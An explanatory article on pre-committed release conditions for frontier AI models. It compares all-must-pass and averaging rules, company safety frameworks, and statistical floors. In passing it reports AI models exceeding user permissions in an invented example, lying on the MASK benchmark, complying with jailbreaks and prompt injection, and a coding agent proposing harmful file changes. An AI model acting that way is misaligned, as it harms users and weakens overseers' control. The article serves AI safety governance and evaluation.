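# Pre-committed release conditions for frontier AI systems, and whether they survive a failed test

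## What a pre-committed release condition is

A pre-committed release condition is a rule about what an AI system must show before its developer releases it. A company or regulator sets the rule before anyone has seen the test results. For example, a company might write in January that its next model must refuse at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, train the model over the spring, test it in June, and release it only if it meets that threshold. In the strict form, the rule contains several such requirements, and missing any one of them blocks the release regardless of the other results. AI companies have published rules of roughly this sort for their most powerful models since 2023, and a few governments have since passed laws that refer to them. The hard question is whether such a rule holds after a model fails, when the developer has already paid for the training and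 wants to sell the result.

### The terms

The rules apply to frontier AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition of these as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The systems that qualify therefore change as more advanced ones appear. The paper's examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now.

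Release means giving people outside the company the use of the system, usually through a chat application or a paid API. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall them. A restricted release goes only to selected users or withholds some abilities. The pause that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 covered general release, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Some companies also set similar conditions on internal use. Google DeepMind's policy does so for large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit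 that evaluates AI models.

A requirement is one item in a release condition. METR quotes one from Elon Musk's company xAI, which will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This requirement sets a numeric floor, the minimum measured performance that permits release. Here the system must decline more than 95% of the questions. A numeric floor can still be lenient. The same xAI policy allows any dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying.

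A release condition with several requirements needs a rule for combining them. Under an all-must-pass rule, failing any one requirement blocks release. Under an averaging rule, a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Anthropic's 2025 policy was all-must-pass on paper. It listed seven criteria for the safeguards around a model that could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, including adversarial testing and rapid repair of any breach. The list included no provision for offsetting a gap in one criterion with a strong result on another.

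Rocket launches in the United States, which are illegal without a licence from a public authority, show the difference. Koessler and colleagues describe how the launch rules once set a separate risk limit of 30 millionths for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A later rule replaced these with one limit of 100 millionths for all three together. That is close to the old total of 90, but low risks from some dangers can now offset a high risk from another. A launch with a debris risk of 60 millionths and 10 for each of the other dangers would have failed under the old limits, but it passes under the new one because its total is 80.

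A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test scores can be part of that evidence, but they don't establish safety without an argument. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the usual arguments are that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards hold even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Under Google DeepMind's policy, once a model reaches one of the company's danger levels, the company can't release it externally until an internal body has judged the safety case adequate.

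Google DeepMind's policy is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does at each risk level. A framework need not contain a release condition. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included conditions for halting a deployment, and most of those conditions did not include numbers.

### When safeguards are needed, and whether they suffice

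Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A release condition determines whether the safeguards the developer has built are good enough. People often confuse the two, partly because "the model passed the threshold" could describe either one.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) measures danger and protection separately. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking exercises. A key control indicator tracks the protection, such as how often testers can jailbreak the model (trick it into breaking its rules). In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% or more on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the developer must protect it at security level 3, so that the yearly chance of $500 million in economic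 damage stays below 1%. If the developer cannot reach level 3, development stops until it can.

That sentence links three quantities: the danger score, the level of protection and the tolerated risk. Fixing any two determines the third, at least in principle. Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet calculate these links with much confidence.

A developer in a hurry also wants opposite results from the two measurements, a low score on Cybench and a high score on a refusal test. It is therefore tempted to put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities or attacking its safeguards. This is why Campos and colleagues want ability tests to estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, using as much effort as a real attacker would.

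Some of the confusion comes from the literature. Koessler and colleagues class capability thresholds as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, the stated standard by which a developer or regulator decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. They reason that a model may go ahead if it is below the threshold, or above it with adequate safety measures. This is sound but incomplete, because the release condition for a model above the threshold depends entirely on what "adequate" means, and a framework can define the threshold precisely without defining that word.

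OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to doing this. It sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but makes the final decision by judging all the evidence. It then separately judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and does not deploy the model if it isn't. The framework lists considerations for that second judgment, such as the scale and probability of harm, but no numerical threshold.

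Caution is easier when a developer is unsure about a capability threshold than when it is unsure about a release condition. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, reported that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models were out before such studies finished. Anthropic switched on the safeguards anyway, at what it called reasonable cost. A developer unsure whether it has met a release condition would have to hold the product back to be cautious.

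### From the first frameworks to the laws of 2026

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under that version, OpenAI could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards, which is close to a true release condition. The company dropped that limit in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

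The general form got a name in 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for "if-then commitments" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, and a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, developed the idea later that year. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay a model that has a certain dangerous ability until certain protections are in place. The primer's main example is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get advice on such a weapon from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer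 that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The "if" is a capability threshold and the "then" outlines a release condition, although "reliably fail" still lacks a number. Part of the appeal was political, because people who thought the dangerous ability was imminent could expect real protections soon, while people who thought it would never arrive could expect to pay for little more than some testing. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the form suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents, and voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

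At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. Most of this remained voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, but legal requirements were starting to emerge. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In both cases, the company still chooses most of the thresholds.

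The frameworks of 2026 reflect both the new laws and some retreat from earlier commitments. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to promise to follow unilaterally. Companies still hold models back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, according to the company's head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar".

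### Why fix the rule early

Once a model is finished, the developer can count the sales lost to each week of delay and see which rival will ship first, while the harm that waiting might prevent remains a probability. The people judging the test result also know which answer their colleagues want. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a level of risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance keeps them from making that argument. Most of the preparation doesn't need the finished model, so Campos and colleagues would have developers set tolerances and thresholds before the final training run, well away from any release deadline. Ordinary risk management already follows this order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of acceptance criteria in the planning stage, before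 any analysis. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer that can no longer move the limit has more reason to produce a flattering measurement. An early limit is therefore only a partial commitment, in the economists' sense of binding one's own later choices, if the test has yet to be designed.

### An invented developer with four requirements

Larkfield is an invented company about to train a frontier model that can work for hours as an agent, using software to carry out tasks for customers. Before training starts, its board adopts a release condition with four requirements, all of which must be met. Three cover risk categories from OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Larkfield leaves out the framework's remaining category, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle better than tests before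 it. The fourth requirement covers theft of the model's weights.

| Requirement | Limit | Numeric floor | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: the model withholds usable help with biological and chemical weapons | Helps on at most 1% of test requests | 99% | 99.8% |
| Cyberattacks: the model does not complete attacks for a hostile user | Completes at most 5% of test attacks | 95% | 98.0% |
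| Unauthorised action: the model stays within the permissions a user gave it | Exceeds them in at most 1% of test tasks | 99% | 98.4% |
| Weight security: an outside team with six weeks cannot copy the weights | No successful copy | None (pass or fail) | Pass |

The first two requirements apply only if the model crosses a capability threshold. Early tests show that it does, because it can coach a novice through making a known weapon and run an attack from start to finish. The other two requirements apply to every frontier model Larkfield builds.

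The finished model clears three requirements and misses one. It exceeded its permissions in 1.6% of tasks, where the limit was 1%. Under an averaging rule it would pass easily, because its three percentages average 98.7 and the three floors average 97.7. Under the rule the board adopted, Larkfield may not release it. (How sure anyone can be that the true rate lies above 1% depends on the number of tasks and the error rates of the test.)

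The company can retrain the model and test it again, which is the purpose of the condition. If it does not want to wait, it could release the model only to twenty vetted customers. Whether that breaks the condition depends on how the board defined "release". The chief executive could also sign a waiver, which permits the release even though the condition still applies and the model has not met it. Or the board could raise the limit from 1% to 2% to allow the release. This is renegotiation, which means weakening, reinterpreting or removing a condition because it blocks a wanted release.

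Or the engineers might discover that a third of the recorded violations came from faulty test tasks, in which the permissions were wrong. Removing those tasks would be an evidence-based revision, a change made because new evidence shows that the condition was badly set, whether or not the change permits a release. Here it would not, because the corrected rate would still be about 1.1%. If half the violations had come from faulty tasks, the model would have passed, and an outsider would have had trouble telling the correction from a renegotiation.

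## Choosing the requirements and making every one mandatory

Larkfield's board took three of its four requirements from OpenAI's list of risk categories. The European Union's Code of Practice has a similar list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A category is too broad to test, so the developer has to break it into routes, the specific ways in which the model could contribute to severe harm. The cyber category contains at least two. A hostile user might direct the model to break into a hospital's network, or an outsider might hijack a model working for the hospital. A model can resist one route and still be vulnerable to the other, so each needs its own requirement.

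Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) worked through the four European categories this way in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, linking 19 public benchmarks to particular harms and those harms to the categories. They concede that coverage is uneven and that some harms may have no benchmark. A developer that starts from the available tests can easily overlook such a gap, because a route without a test never produces a failure. Listing the routes first and then looking for tests is safer.

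### What makes a good requirement

A requirement has to be measurable. "The model must not help attackers" becomes measurable once someone specifies the test, the scoring and the threshold. The European code requires criteria to be measurable and fixed in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Even then the score can hide failures, because it is usually an average over many test items. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google checklist for machine-learning systems by Breck, Cai and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by 50%. It suggests absolute limits for each important slice of the data, such as an error rate below 5%. Emmerson's group found a large effect of this kind in safety tests, where they put each item to 18 models in several wordings and in a simulated working environment.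 Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of averaging its responses. Larkfield's weapons requirement has the same weakness, because a model could stay within the 1% limit while helping with every request about one pathogen.

Each requirement also needs a named owner who is responsible for running the test on time and reporting the result. Without one, a test can be skipped before a release and nobody has to explain why. Under the European code, companies should assign responsibility for systemic risks, including ownership, at every level of the organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of eight AI companies.

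Finally, no requirement should repeat another. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) describes an index of countries' readiness for online business that included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. Averaging two such measures can give one underlying quality double weight. When every requirement is mandatory, there are no weights to distort, but a duplicate still gives a safe model another chance to fail by bad luck and makes the list look more thorough than it is.

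Correlated results alone don't prove that two tests are duplicates, as the handbook also points out. Well-trained models may do well on both a weapons test and a hacking test, although the two cover different harms. A better check is whether a model could plausibly fail one test while passing the other, and whether that failure would open a separate route to harm.

### What belongs in the mandatory set

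A requirement belongs in the mandatory set if the developer would hold the model back for that failure alone, even if every other result were excellent. Speed, price and general usefulness don't meet this standard. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI agents, makes a similar distinction. It recommends hard caps on catastrophic events and on violations of absolute rules, along with minimum standards for audit records. Developers then improve usefulness, speed and cost within those limits. Engineers can use other measurements to find faults, but those results don't affect the release decision.

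Some results warrant a closer look but not an automatic block. The OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, awards its badge only to projects that meet every "must" criterion. A project may miss a "should" criterion if it gives a justification, and it need only consider a "suggested" one. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, sets each metric to observe, review or block. It also has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, that block release even if someone has mistakenly set the metric to observe. A frontier developer needs a similar fixed list, since it could otherwise avoid blocking a failed model by changing the requirement from "block" to "review".

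Harmful manipulation is hard to sort because it can lead to severe harm but the tests for it are weak. When Emmerson and colleagues reworded test items and had a person check whether each still tested the same harm, manipulation items did so least often. A minimum score on such a test might block or release models more or less arbitrarily. The developer could instead use the score to inform its judgement and make a firmer requirement mandatory, such as a working system for detecting manipulation after release.

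### The rule and its rivals

Suppose there are n requirements. Write s₁ for the score on requirement 1 and f₁ for its numeric floor, and so on up to sₙ and fₙ. The all-must-pass rule is:

**Release only if s₁ ≥ f₁ and s₂ ≥ f₂ and … and sₙ ≥ fₙ.**

An averaging rule gives each requirement a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and compares one combined number with a required average T. The weighted arithmetic mean adds the weighted scores:

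**Release if w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T.**

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

**Release if s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ ≥ T.**

The geometric mean penalises a low score more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. With equal weights, a model that halves one score has to double another to compensate. A model that scores 99, 98, 97 and 60 on four equally weighted requirements would meet a required average of 85 by either mean, but it would fail a floor of 80 for each requirement.

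| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of at least 85 | (99 + 98 + 97 + 60) ÷ 4 | 88.5 | Release |
| Geometric mean of at least 85 | Fourth root of 99 × 98 × 97 × 60 | About 86.7 | Release |
| Every score at least 80 | 60 is below 80 | One failure | Block |

The geometric mean adds little protection here. If the other three scores stayed the same, the release could still pass with a fourth score as low as 46 under the arithmetic mean, or about 55.5 under the geometric mean.

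Raising the required average doesn't solve the problem either. The required arithmetic mean would have to be at least 95 to block every model that scores below 80 on one requirement, even if it scores 100 on the other three. That rule would also block a model that scored 90 on all four, ten points above every floor. The European Commission and OECD handbook also considers both kinds of mean unsuitable when a gain on one goal must not make up for a loss on another. It adds that the weights in an average set how large a gain on one result makes up for a given loss on another, and do not measure importance, though people tend to assume they do.

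Averaging rules nonetheless appear in designs meant for regulated industries. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios. A human decides when the rate is between 80% and 95%. The paper opens with a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. The bank is legally liable for such misses. If the agent had missed the same two in a run of 40 cases, its pass rate would have been 95%, and the certificate would have approved it. The experiments tested ways of generating the scenarios, not the approval rule.

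### Three published designs

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses the ProofAgent Index to score an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: its behaviour in adversarial tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. The index is the geometric mean of the four scores, normally with equal weights, so a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. In the published trial, an agent needed 65 to count as "ready with caveats" and 85 to count as "ready". Certain failures, such as a prohibited use or a critical safety failure, trigger a hard block, which caps the index at 64 however high the average. An agent must therefore avoid every one of these failures to receive either rating.

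Bousetouane tested the index on twelve setups, which combined three language models of different strength, two industries (healthcare and finance), and either weak or full instructions and controls. Each setup's index came from 25 test turns, and 10 different turns then determined whether the setup passed or failed. Eight failed. In 31 of the 32 possible pairs of a failing and a passing setup, the failing one had the lower index, and the remaining pair tied at 80. This gives the reported ranking score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

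The published figures are less favourable to the design than that number suggests. The six setups that triggered a hard block already averaged below 57, so the cap never changed a score. The failing setup that reached 80 used the weakest model, in healthcare. It scored 52 for behaviour, but scores of 92, 92 and 93 on the other dimensions raised its average, and it triggered no hard block. A floor of 60 on every dimension would have separated the passing setups from the failing ones, although such a threshold is easy to find in hindsight with only twelve cases.

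The behaviour score alone would also have separated the passing setups from the failing ones, since every failing setup scored about 52 or lower and every passing one scored at least 96. Yet the paper's comparison of simpler predictors gives behaviour alone a ranking score of only 0.80. The paper also reports that removing the cap makes the ranking worse, which cannot happen if the cap changed nothing. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the firm behind the index and the software that computes it, so independent replication matters more than usual.

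*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence to operate based on scores for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. For high-risk uses, every score must reach the threshold for the country and sector, instead of being averaged with the others. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. A policy may use a weighted average for low-risk administrative systems if it says so explicitly.

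The formula needs correcting before anyone could adopt it. It compares the lowest of the five scores with a set of thresholds, which works only if the thresholds are equal. If they differ, each score must be compared with its own threshold, as Saparning's text says. The proposal also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm. Read literally, this definition would let a more dangerous system score higher and pass more easily. Saparning reports no empirical test and relies on an analogy with aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where one critical failure can ground an aircraft or stop a reactor.

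*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule directly. Its design controls individual actions by a running agent, so it is not a release condition, but it combines results by the same logic. The agent may act only if every mandatory gate returns a pass. In the main test, a coding agent proposed file changes in 174 constructed cases, half of them harmful. Of the harmful changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent for human review.

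The rival rule added up three weighted alarms and blocked a change if the total reached 0.6. Its weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 matched an example in a software vendor's documentation, and no single alarm could block a change. The rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The gates let through none of the 63. They missed 7 of the 24 at first, and none after Zabolotnii repaired the gaps the test exposed.

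However, the weighted sum matched the gates in every case once Zabolotnii lowered its threshold to 0.05. Suppose each alarm is either on or off, and each is the only one on in at least one case. The two rules then agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single alarm is then enough to cause a refusal. A score can therefore work as well as gates if its weights and threshold rule out all offsetting. But release tests usually produce graded results such as 60 or 97, and no required average of such results is equivalent to a set of separate minimum scores.

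In a further test, an OpenAI model wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and both rules let through the same 35 of the 79 harmful changes. Some of these were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but the rules still missed 16 of the 62 that were within it. Combining results strictly cannot make up for a missing detector or for a route to harm that the release condition leaves out. All the cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii does not claim that they establish safety in real use.

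### Why missing evidence must count as failure

Suppose the developer in the four-score example never runs the fourth test. If the rules ignore missing scores, the average rises from 88.5 to 98, and the all-must-pass rule now permits release too, because no recorded score is below 80. The developer therefore benefits from skipping the test it expected to fail, unless the rules count a missing result as a failure.

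The published designs mostly agree that missing evidence should count against a release. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), which covers checks on packages of agent software, fails any release with missing evidence, regardless of its quality score. *AGO AI Quality Gate* sends such cases to a person or marks them "not evaluable", and never approves them automatically. Bousetouane's index caps the score until the evidence arrives, and Zabolotnii's gates treat "unknown" like "failed". Saparning's proposal checks that the evidence is complete before any scoring, but lets a policy refer gaps to a human reviewer. In a strict release condition, that reviewer should be able to order the missing test but not to approve the model without it.

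Evidence is often missing for innocent reasons. In the study by Emmerson and colleagues, one of the two AI graders refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tried to place 30 publicly available agents on a scale of engineering quality, but could not decide the level of 12 because the AI judges had not seen the necessary files. When the researchers changed which files the judges saw, only 11 of 22 agents kept the same level. They recorded the undecided cases as undetermined rather than failed. This distinction is useful because an untested model needs a test, while a model that failed may need retraining, though neither should be released in the meantime.

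Sometimes a requirement doesn't apply. Zabolotnii allows a gate to drop out only if the policy has recorded its scope and the reason. By the same logic, Larkfield would have to show that a model is below the capability threshold before leaving out the weapons test.

### The case against strict rules

Critics can object that an all-must-pass rule ignores trade-offs. A model that scores 99 on three requirements and 79 on the fourth fails, even though it may well be safer overall than a model that passes with 80 on all four.

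If two of a developer's tests measure the same kind of harm in the same unit, it can combine them into one requirement with one limit. The rocket-launch rule that pooled three dangers into one limit was defensible because it expressed all three as risks on the same scale. But refusing more weapons requests doesn't help a customer whose files an agent deletes without permission, so those results need separate limits. Once a model meets every minimum, the developer can still balance safety margins against usefulness and cost. It can also consider the model's expected benefits when it sets the minimums, before it knows which result will be inconvenient.

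This answers only part of the objection. Zabolotnii acknowledges that refusing by default can do harm, such as by delaying medical care. Withholding a useful model can do similar harm. That harm is easier to justify when the failure could lead to mass casualties than when it concerns an ordinary defect, which is another reason to keep ordinary defects out of the mandatory set.

The other main objection is that one badly chosen requirement can block a safe model. If twenty equally weighted requirements are scored out of 100, a faulty one can move the average by at most five points, but under an all-must-pass rule, failing it is enough to block release. Longer lists increase this risk. Breck and colleagues proposed 28 tests and surveyed several dozen Google teams, and no test was in use at more than 80% of them. At least a fifth of the teams would therefore have failed a rule that required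 all 28. Breck and colleagues' own scoring system is more forgiving. As Naik and colleagues describe it, a team earns points within each of four sections, and its final score is its lowest section total. A team can therefore miss a test and still earn points, but high totals in other sections can't make up for a neglected one.

For severe harms, a short list of mandatory requirements is better than averaging within each section, which would let a good result on one route to harm offset a bad result on another. The developer can try each requirement on its older models before adopting it. If a model that has been widely used for a year without serious trouble fails, the test may be faulty or the floor too high. If a model with a known dangerous flaw passes, the requirement is too weak. These trials find some mistakes before a release depends on the result. The developer will discover the rest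 only when a requirement blocks a finished model, and by then it has a strong incentive to call even a sound requirement a mistake.

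## Setting a numeric floor and testing whether the model clears it

A developer can better defend an inconvenient requirement if it recorded how it chose the floor. Larkfield's 1% limit on unauthorised actions looks arbitrary, and a chief executive who wants to release a model that measured 1.6% will ask why the limit isn't 2%. The board will have no good answer if it chose 1% only because it is a round number.

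### Where the number comes from

A developer can best justify a floor by deciding how much harm it will tolerate, estimating how often a failure causes that harm, and calculating the highest acceptable failure rate. Suppose Larkfield expects customers to give its agent 10 million tasks a year. Its engineers estimate that one unauthorised action in 100,000 does serious damage, such as wiping a company's records, and the board will tolerate one such incident a year. If the agent exceeded its permissions in 1% of tasks, it would do so 100,000 times a year and cause about one serious incident, so the limit is 1%. A cautious board might halve that to 0.5%. Stelling and colleagues argue for safety margins of this kind because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

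The least reliable number is the estimate of one in 100,000. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the same limit permits ten serious incidents a year, and for biological weapons there is hardly any record to base an estimate on. But critics can at least dispute each number separately, and new evidence about one of them is a reason to change the limit, regardless of who wants the release. Few companies have set a limit this specific. All twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

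A developer with no stated tolerance can require a new model to do no worse than its previous one. This needs no estimate of harm, and the old model's record in use is some reason to accept its level of risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this method, called non-inferiority testing, among the uses of statistics in safety cases. The developer picks a margin, say half a percentage point, and must show that the new model isn't worse by more than that. Finding no significant difference between the models proves little if the test was small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, would detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts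 for each model.

Standards can also drift under this method. If each model's failure rate may be half a percentage point higher than the last model's, a rate of 1% can reach 3.5% after five releases without any of them breaking the rule. A given failure rate also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, because the help that gets through is better. Some companies measure their risk against competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues think could weaken standards across the industry.

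Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine a declared level with an outside minimum. Their software checks AI applications against the European Union's AI Act, which requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number. They derive one as follows:

**τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)**

The system must reach a pass rate of τ_deploy, which is the higher of τ_baseline − δ and τ_floor. τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider permits, and τ_floor is the minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or standard. If a provider claimed 97% and permits a drop of 2 points, and the field's minimum is 90%, the system must score 95%. If the provider claimed only 91%, subtracting 2 points gives 89%, so the minimum of 90% applies.

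A provider that expects trouble can declare a modest baseline, leaving only the field's minimum as protection. If it declares a new, lower baseline after every release, the threshold also drifts down towards that minimum. Paul and Nandy's answer is disclosure, with the software recording all three inputs and their sources so that an assessor can dispute them. They concede that the numbers rest on expert judgement for now.

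Many working floors are based on how the system already performs. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate that requires an AI application to pass at least 95% of its safety interactions. The thresholds came from pilot runs and balance stability against speed of release. A build that narrowly misses goes to a person for review, and the gate rolls back any build below 66.5%. The paper describes 95% as near-zero tolerance for failures, although it permits one failure in twenty. A floor based on existing performance is useful for catching a sudden decline, but it doesn't reflect how much harm the failures do.

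### xAI's limits, and scores without a floor

xAI is one of the few frontier developers to have published numeric release criteria. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, contained the two limits described earlier, 1 in 20 for answers to restricted questions and 1 in 2 for dishonesty on MASK. The company did not explain how it arrived at either, though it planned to add more.

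xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, no longer has any numeric release criteria. The company now accepts or rejects a risk by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", with a safety margin of unstated size. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Outsiders can't check this because the framework doesn't include any such thresholds.

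The MASK limit had done little to restrain xAI while it lasted. In August 2025 the company released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). In the card, xAI did not mention the limit and played down the result on the grounds that few people would use the model as a general assistant. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's intended use. It also argued that meeting the limits was little evidence of safety.

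Small changes in a test can also move a model across a limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to Microsoft Azure's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens biology questions missed 3% of restricted ones, but 20% when the test added prompt injection (text meant to override the system's instructions). With a 5% limit on its miss rate, the filter would have passed the first test and failed the second. For Grok 4.6, xAI used a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, and the dishonesty rate was 1.9%. The new grading may well be more accurate, but a 50% limit written for the old grading would mean something different under the new one. A release condition therefore has to specify the test settings and the grading along with the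 number.

Most published scores have no floor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stated no minimum for this test, so readers can't tell whether it would have chosen a floor of 90%, which the model would have cleared, or 95%, which it would have missed. The improvement is large, but beating a model that refused only 59% of requests doesn't establish much. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to stop attacks, so refusals are only one layer of its protection.

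The Grok 4.6 card likewise lists each score beside the previous model's. The new model complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73%, but its compliance on another jailbreak test, StrongREJECT, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The card sets no limit on how much a score may worsen. A limit of one percentage point would have blocked the release because of the StrongREJECT result.

### Why the confidence bound has to clear the floor

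A floor applies to the model's true failure rate, which a test can only estimate. Suppose each of Larkfield's tests had 500 items. On the weapons test the model helped once, a failure rate of 0.2%. The Clopper-Pearson exact method gives a 95% upper confidence bound, the highest true rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few failures. For one failure in 500 the bound is 0.95%, just inside the 1% limit. If the model had helped twice, the bound would have been about 1.25%, and the model would have missed the floor despite a raw score of 99.6%.

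On the permissions test, the model failed eight times in 500. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.9%, far above the limit. The condition requires the developer to show that the model is under the limit, so doubt counts against release, just as missing evidence does. Release can therefore be blocked without proof that the model is over the limit. Larkfield's chief executive could honestly say that the test hasn't provided that proof, because a model whose true rate was exactly 1% would fail at least eight times in about 13% of such tests.

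If the raw score were enough, a developer could pass by testing very little. A model that fails none of 20 trials scores 100%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The calculation is simplest when the test allows no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

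| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by n. Each tenfold cut in the tolerated rate takes about ten times as many trials, and existing test sets are soon too small. The largest of the eight public sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still get a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts about 59% of the time. To bound the rate at one failure in 10,000, a developer would need nearly 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for some catastrophic harms, and Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

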